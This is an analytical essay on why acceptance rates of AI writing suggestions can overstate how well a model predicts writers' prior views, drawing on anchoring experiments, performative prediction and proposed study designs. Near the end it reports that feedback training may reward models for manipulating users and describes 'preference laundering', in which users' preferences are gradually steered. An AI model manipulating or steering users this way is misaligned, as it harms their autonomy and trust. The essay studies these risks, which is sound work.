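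The text editor requested a suggestion after a pause of only 100 milliseconds, and the model took about another half second to respond, so many suggestions probably appeared when the writer was already typing again. Some may have contained exactly the words the writer was about to type, but the log would record them as rejections.

Of the 10,539 rejected suggestions, about 3,290 stayed on the screen for more than half a second, giving participants at least some time to consider them. If all the accepted suggestions stayed that long too, leaving out the quick dismissals raises the acceptance rate from 12.3% to 31%.

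In the first worked example, suppose writers are too absorbed in typing to consider 60% of the suggestions. They would consider 8 of the 20 matches and accept about 7, and consider 32 of the 80 other suggestions and accept about 10. The acceptance rate would be 17%, slightly below the match rate of 20%. So with the same model and the same judgements, the acceptance rate overstates prior fit when writers consider every suggestion and understates it when they are busy. The share of accepted suggestions that are matches is 43% in both cases.

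Studies of programmers also show how much acceptance depends on what a person is doing. In *Reading Between the Lines*, programmers accepted 80% of the suggestions that appeared while they were thinking about or checking a suggestion, but 7% of those that appeared while they were writing new code. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) distinguishes rejections caused by a poor suggestion from those made because the programmer did not want one at that moment. A rejected suggestion can also be useful, for example when it gets the details wrong but reminds a programmer of a function.

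Some people type out a suggested line themselves instead of pressing Tab. Hutchison and colleagues counted this as a "slow accept", and 34 of their 55 students did it at least once. A log that records only the Tab key would show these lines as rejected. But typing the same words does not prove that the student intended them before seeing the suggestion, since they could have copied them from the screen.

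### Higher acceptance when views agree

One could argue that acceptance at least partly reflects a writer's views, because people accept more from an assistant that shares them. In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants took 15% of their sentences entirely from an assistant they agreed with and 8% from one they disagreed with.

Acceptance still gives some evidence of a writer's preferences. In the first worked example, it raises the probability of a match from 20% to 43%. In the 2023 figures, if half the participants agree with the assistant and everyone writes the same number of sentences, 15 of every 23 fully accepted sentences come from people who agree. A researcher who learns that someone accepted a whole sentence could therefore raise the probability that this person already shared the assistant's view from 50% to 65%. Even this may be slightly too high, because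 it relies on participants' memories of their earlier opinions.

A writer can also share the assistant's view without wanting to say what it suggests. P4 agreed that social media is harmful but would have given a different reason.

Acceptance rates also indicate how useful people find an assistant. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) found that programmers accepted 27% of Copilot's suggestions, and that usage measures such as acceptance rate were linked to how productive they felt. But a suggestion can save someone time without being what they would have written. Comparing acceptance rates is most informative when two versions of an assistant have similar users, the same interface and suggestions of similar length. Even then, the version with the higher rate might be more persuasive rather than better at predicting what people want.

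### Preferring the suggestion on reflection

Another objection is that suggestions should not be judged by how well they match what the writer had planned, because people write partly to improve on their first thoughts and a suggestion may help them do so. In Bhat's study of amateur reviewers, one writer had typed "funny", noticed "heartwarming" among the suggestions and thought it was better. It would be odd to call that change a mistake just because it departed from the original wording.

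If a writer would still choose a suggestion after careful thought, that is a good reason to value it, and perhaps a better one than a match with a hasty first draft. But it does not show that the model had inferred what the writer wanted. Someone can love a novel they found on a train even though the person who left it there knew nothing about their taste.

Acceptance is also weak evidence of careful thought. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight suggestions for revising a research proposal they had just written. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as citing an invented theory or recommending irrelevant data. The researchers randomly assigned the 129 students to two groups. One group only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other also wrote a brief reason for each decision.

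| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 65% | 81% |
| Decision and written reason | 41% | 86% |

When students had to give a brief reason, their acceptance rate for flawed suggestions fell by 24 percentage points, a drop of more than a third. Their acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but the rise was not significant. Flawed suggestions fell from 45% to 32% of everything students accepted.

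Requiring students to give reasons reduced their acceptance of flawed suggestions much more than their acceptance of sound ones, which suggests that they were not only inventing reasons for whatever they were inclined to accept. Their reasons were often thin, though, such as "worth adding", and choice-blindness experiments have shown that people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made.

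The results may not apply directly to inline suggestions about opinions. The students judged a list of revisions to a finished draft, and most of the flaws were errors they could in principle discover. A one-sided post about social media may contain no errors, so a writer could endorse each sentence on reflection and still be unhappy with the post's overall balance.

A better test would show writers the arguments the assistant had left out and a version they had drafted without help, then ask them a few days later which text they preferred. If they still chose the suggested sentences, researchers could reasonably say the assistant had helped them express a considered view. To show that it had also predicted that view, researchers would need a record of the writers' views from before the suggestions appeared.

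### Writers with no settled preference

Many writers may have no prior preference that a suggestion could match or distort. A person who has never thought much about social media may work out an opinion while writing about it, as self-perception theory predicts. In the pull model, such a person has no definite x to start from.

The assistant may have helped to form a preference where the writer had none, which is a serious objection to describing every influence as a departure from what the writer "really" wanted. But acceptance still does not show that the model had identified an existing preference. If the writer had not yet formed one, there was none to identify, and the acceptance records a preference that formed partly in response to the suggestion.

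The 2023 experiment suggests that at least half of the participants would have accepted some text from whichever assistant they received. The two assistants argued for opposite positions, and about three quarters of the participants who had an assistant accepted at least some of its text. Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the two groups should have been similar. If 75 out of 100 people would accept text from one assistant and 75 would accept text from the other, at least 50 would accept text from both.

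Some of the suggestions that writers accepted may have been neutral, since not every suggestion took the intended side. Their acceptance therefore does not prove that half of them would have argued either case. Researchers could learn more by randomly offering each writer a favourable or a critical sentence, of similar length and style, at the same point in the text. If writers accepted both kinds equally often, acceptance would depend mainly on what the assistant happened to offer. A large difference would suggest that writers had a preference, even if they could not have put it into words.

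Most writers have probably made up their minds about some things and not others. P13 rejected one suggestion because they had no personal experience of what it described, and another because it was more negative than they wanted to be. P7 thought a suggestion was fine but rejected it because they preferred to make the point in their own way. A model may learn such limits from a writer's past texts, and when the writer accepts a suggestion, that may show that the suggestion stayed within them. But the writer might have accepted a quite different argument within the same limits if the assistant had offered it first.

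## Predictions that change the preferences they are tested on

When a writer accepts one argument but would have accepted another if the assistant had offered it first, her finished text depends partly on the model behind the assistant. A developer who tests the model's predictions against that text is using data the model helped produce. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is meant to predict.

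*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the customer becomes more likely to default. The bank's prediction then looks accurate partly because the bank acted on it.

### Stable and optimal models

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source, and the developer looks for the model with the lowest average error on them. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model in use. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is running. A loss function, ℓ(Z; θ), gives the size of the model's error on a single case, Z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about (E stands for the average):

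PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θ)

A model is stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that the stable model produces. A developer who collects those data and retrains will get the same model back. A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each rival judged on the data that the rival itself would produce. In symbols:

θ(stable) minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z from D(θ(stable))

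θ(optimal) minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z from D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal predictions can differ. To put numbers on their example, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and every extra 10 percentage points in the prediction raise the chance of heads by 2 points. The stable prediction is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal prediction, which gives the lowest average squared error, is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Predicting 83% overstates the chance of heads, but it also moves the coin further from 50:50, which makes each toss easier to predict. The average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable prediction.

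If influence makes writers more predictable, a developer who minimizes performative risk could therefore end up with a more influential assistant. Neither definition refers to a writer's prior preference.

Developers usually want low performative risk, but stable models are easier to find and check, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close to each other, though the distance depends on the problem. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

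Writing assistants may not meet these conditions. Abrupt changes in the data are common where a decision depends on whether a prediction crosses a threshold, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). Gmail's Smart Compose had such a threshold, so a tiny change in the model could make a suggestion appear or disappear.

### Retraining on a writer whose view has moved

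In the pull model, suggestions can score well on accuracy even after they have changed the writer's position. The woman who saw a suggestion at 4 moved a quarter of the way toward it, from 2 to 2.5. The developer compares the suggestion with her text, finds an error of 1.5 points and retrains the model to suggest 2.5. If her new position lasts, the next suggestion matches it exactly and the measured error stays at zero, even though she is half a point from her original view.

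A man also starts at 2, and suggestions pull him equally strongly, but he returns to 2 before each round. The first suggestion he sees also moves him to 2.5. When the retrained model suggests 2.5, he writes at 2.125, a quarter of the way from 2 to 2.5, and the developer retrains the model again.

| Round | Suggestion to her | She writes | Error | Suggestion to him | He writes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
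| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.125 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.125 | 2.031 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.031 | 2.008 | 0.023 |

With him, each round of retraining removes three quarters of the remaining distance between the suggestions and 2. The model scores better with the woman, even though its suggestions never reach her original view.

Perdomo and colleagues' framework fits the man. They assume that a given model always produces the same data, whenever the developer deploys it, so earlier suggestions leave no trace. Thejaswi and colleagues made a related assumption when they gave each writer a lasting preferred style. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption and let people's response depend on their current state as well as on the model:

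d′ = Tr(d; θ)

Here d describes the population before the model acts, and d′ describes it afterwards. In one of their examples, the new state mixes the old one with the response to the latest model, much as the woman's new position is three quarters her old position and one quarter the suggestion.

Her final position depends on the first suggestion. If it had been at 0 instead of 4, she would have moved to 1.5, and the retrained model would have matched her there too. The model's error is zero at every such endpoint, so the developer cannot use the error to tell which is closest to her original view.

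A population's memory can also prevent retraining from settling at all. In another example from Brown and colleagues, each outcome depends on the previous outcome and the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the next outcome is 1 + 0.6 × the last outcome + 0.6 × the prediction. If the developer always retrains the model to predict the last outcome, outcomes that start at 1 rise to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing. Without the term for the last outcome, they would level off at 2.5.

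More sophisticated checks on the same data may also miss the influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions are computationally indistinguishable from them, meaning that no efficient test can tell the two apart.

Something like this retraining could happen in a real e-mail program. Google trained each user's personal Smart Compose model on the user's sent mail, which, once Smart Compose was running, included suggestions the user had accepted. Unless Google removed these suggestions before training, the personal model would have learned some of Smart Compose's wording as if it were the user's own.

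### Predicted ratings for films, television and jokes

Research on recommender systems, which predict what people will like, provided evidence of this problem long before writing assistants ran on language models. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users of MovieLens, a website that predicts how users will rate films, to re-rate films. Some users saw a "prediction" that was their earlier rating, which the researchers had randomly raised by a point, lowered by a point or left unchanged.

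The new ratings tended to move in the same direction as the altered predictions. According to Sami's (2009) lecture slides summarizing the study, about 60% of repeat ratings were consistent with the first, and consistency rose when users saw an accurate prediction. A developer could mistake this rise for evidence that the system predicts users' preferences well, when part of the agreement comes from showing them the predictions.

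Users in this study were rating films from memory, so the prediction might have served as a reminder. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* by having people rate something they had just watched for the first time. Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgement to move towards a number they have already seen.

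In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. Most also saw an invented prediction of their own rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. Among people who saw a confidently worded prediction before watching, ratings averaged 2.78 with the low number and 3.48 with the high one (d = 0.71). People who saw no prediction averaged 3.22. The predictions differed by 3 points and the average ratings by 0.70, a pull of about 0.23 rating points per point of prediction.

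The prediction had a similar effect when people saw it after the episode, with averages of 2.88 and 3.43. It therefore probably influenced how people chose a rating more than how they experienced the episode.

When the researchers described the system as early-stage and its prediction as tentative, the averages were 2.83 and 3.08, a difference that was not significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people respond less to a system they consider unreliable. That is plausible, but the groups had only about 30 people each, and the two effects differ by 0.45 points with a standard error of roughly 0.35, so chance could explain the difference.

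The second experiment had 197 participants and used a real recommender system. For each person, the system chose a programme they had not seen, then displayed its true prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction.

| Prediction displayed | Average rating, compared with the true prediction |
|---|---|
| 1.5 points too high | +0.40 |
| True prediction | +0.13 |
| 1.5 points too low | −0.12 |
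| None | +0.14 |

These averages show how a wrong prediction can look more accurate by influencing the ratings it is tested on. Viewers who saw no number rated the programme about 0.14 points above the true prediction. If those shown the inflated number had ignored it, they would have done the same, and their ratings would have averaged 1.36 points below that number. Their actual ratings averaged only 1.10 points below it, so the prediction's influence made its average error about a fifth smaller. With the deflated number, the average gap shrank from 1.64 to 1.38 points.

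In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes while seeing predictions that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 points in either direction. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for every point of shift, a pull of 0.35. People varied widely, with correlations between the shift and a person's ratings ranging from −0.27 to 0.87. In a later journal article, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), the researchers describe the effect as linear, which the pull model also assumes.

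These effects do not carry over to inline suggestions. A predicted rating is on the same scale as the answer, so a viewer can adopt it without thinking about the programme. A suggested sentence contains an argument that the writer can examine, though writers do not always do so. The experiments do show that agreement between a displayed prediction and a later answer can overstate how accurately the system had modelled the person's preferences.

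### Bias passed from people to an AI and on to other people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a small bias through several stages. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half were happier, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets as "more sad", although these were also evenly divided.

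A second group of 50 people first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then continued with the program, answering each set before seeing the program's answer. They now answered "more sad" 56.3% of the time, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. Because they answered first, they could not have just copied the program's answers. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant increase.

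The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with 3% of them switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. If nothing in the pictures helps predict an answer, always choosing the more common one produces the fewest errors. Records of accepted suggestions may be inconsistent too, since people accept text for many reasons. A model trained on them might turn a slight overall preference into a strong one, though this experiment did not test that.

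This experiment showed that bias can pass from people to an AI and then to other people. The researchers did not retrain the program on the second group's answers, so they did not show that the bias keeps growing if the cycle repeats.

Influence from an AI can also make people more accurate. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working with an accurate program reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while working with a biased program shifted their estimates towards its bias. People believed that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

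None of these experiments involved writing. The tasks with faces and dots also had correct answers, so the researchers could distinguish learning from distortion. Someone who changes their mind about a congestion charge after reading a suggestion may have learned something or had their judgment distorted, and there is no correct rating to check their new opinion against.

### Training on feedback from people the model has influenced

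Developers can also train or adjust a model using people's reactions to its answers. *UPSHIFT* (2026) presents a method for adjusting the model without retraining it. The method compares the model's internal activity when it first answers with its activity when it answers again after the user's feedback. It averages these differences over many sessions and shifts later answers in the same direction.

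Users give feedback in reaction to what the model wrote first. If the first answer mentions one statistic and the user asks for more statistics, the method may record a preference for them that the user would not have expressed after a different answer. The user may be happy with the result, but the feedback does not show whether they had the preference before reading the first answer.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users' preferences towards something commercially or politically valuable. The system then appears to serve its users by giving them what they have come to want.

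This could happen without anyone intending it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. Studies have also found that models become more persuasive when developers train them on whether the user was convinced. These findings are about AI systems in general, not inline assistants in particular.

One response is to limit how far a system may shift people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on the shift at each step and another on the total shift over a period. The shift is the difference between how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed under a baseline, such as a system that intervenes as little as possible.

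Under a limit of 0.25 points per step, the assistant could not have shown the woman in the retraining example the suggestion at 4, because it moved her by 0.5. It could have shown her one at 3, which would have moved her by 0.25. But to apply the limit, the developer would need to know that she started at 2 and would have stayed there without a suggestion. The developer can learn only the 2.5 from her finished text.

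### Recording intentions before the suggestion appears

Collecting ordinary usage data and subtracting the influence of predictions afterwards worked poorly for recommender systems, according to *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014), probably because anchoring differs so much between people and between items. The paper recommends preventing the bias when people give their ratings.

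The most direct way to do so is to ask people first. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the MovieLens home page asked users what ratings they expected to give films they had not seen. GroupLens (2024) published these expectations with users' ratings and recommendations.

A writing experiment could ask participants to note their next point in a few words before the editor shows a suggestion. Researchers would then judge whether the suggestion made the same point. The note would record what the person was about to say, whereas a survey taken weeks earlier records a general position.

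The same intention can appear in very different words. A resident writing about the congestion charge might note "bad for night workers", and the assistant might suggest "people on late shifts have no bus to take". A program that counts shared words would find no match, but a human judge might see the same objection in both. Another judge might disagree, because the suggestion adds a reason that is not in the note. At least two people should therefore judge each pair of note and suggestion, without knowing whether the writer accepted the suggestion.

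Taking notes may also change the writing. A person who has written down a point may feel committed to it and reject suggestions they would otherwise have accepted. Some people work out what they think as they write, so a suggestion could match a point that isn't in their notes but that they would have reached two sentences later. Researchers could ask only a random half of participants for notes, to see how much the notes affect acceptance of suggestions and the finished texts.

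### Hiding a random half of the suggestions

Researchers can withhold a random half of the suggestions and compare the hidden ones with what people write next, without asking participants to state anything. Perdomo and colleagues call a model's average loss on data that people produced under a different model the "decoupled performative risk". Here the different "model" is an editor that shows no suggestions.

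Suppose an assistant hides 500 suggestions, and judges find that writers made the same point anyway in 100 of those cases. The estimated prior fit is then 20%, regardless of how many displayed suggestions the writers accept.

Even the 20% includes matches that required no information about the writer. Judges could estimate how many by comparing each text with a hidden suggestion the model made for someone else answering the same question. If 15% of these pairs matched, the model's information about the writer, including the text so far, would account for only five of the 20 percentage points.

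The result depends on how strictly the judges define a match. They will miss reworded points if they require identical words, and count coincidences if they accept any shared topic, because two texts about a congestion charge will probably both mention traffic. Reporting the result under several definitions would show how much the definition affects it.

Hiding a suggestion also does not remove the effect of suggestions the person has already seen. In the retraining example, a developer who hid the second suggestion would find that the woman wrote at 2.5, as the model predicted. The test would correctly measure how well the prediction fit her current preference but miss the half-point change in that preference. Researchers can solve this within one session by hiding every suggestion from some randomly chosen writers. To measure influence from earlier sessions, they need people who have never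 used the assistant, and such people are becoming harder to find.

### Showing randomly chosen alternatives

Researchers can also vary the content of the suggestions. The joke experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues did this with ratings, and the pull model shows what researchers could learn from it. In an experiment on writing, one randomly chosen group could see suggestions at 4 and another at 0. If their texts average 2.5 and 1.5, a difference of four points in the suggestions has produced a difference of one point in the texts, so λ is 0.25. Researchers can then work backwards to the average prior preference:

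x = (x′ − λs) / (1 − λ) = (2.5 − 0.25 × 4) / 0.75 = 2

This recovers the original position even though everyone saw a suggestion, but it assumes that people move the same fraction of the distance whatever the suggestion. If writers found the suggestion at 0 implausible and ignored it, the second group would stay at 2. The estimated pull would then be 0.125 and the estimated prior preference about 2.29, which is too high. A third group that sees no suggestions would reveal the mistake.

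The formula also gives only a group average, which can be wrong if people with certain views are easier to sway than others. The suggestions must also be similar in length and quality, which is harder to arrange with sentences than with star ratings. If they aren't similar, the texts may differ simply because one argument is better written.

### Asking again later

None of these methods shows whether a change lasts. In the first round of the retraining example, the woman and the man both move from 2 to 2.5, and nothing in their texts distinguishes them. A survey some weeks later would distinguish them, because she would still answer 2.5 and he would answer 2. Researchers should ask people for their current opinion and compare it with a record from before the experiment, since their memories of their earlier views can shift too.

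*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI companions. Developers typically train models on preferences from single interactions, when an AI that seeks a relationship with the user appears most attractive. People may want something else after repeated use.

A later survey cannot by itself show whether the suggestion matched the woman's opinion before she saw it. If she still answers 2.5, she may have found the suggested argument convincing, or she may be repeating what she remembers writing. Other events can also change her mind between the two surveys. Researchers can account for such events on average by randomly assigning some people to write without an assistant, but the comparison becomes less reliable if many people drop out, especially if those who disliked the assistant are less likely to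 return.
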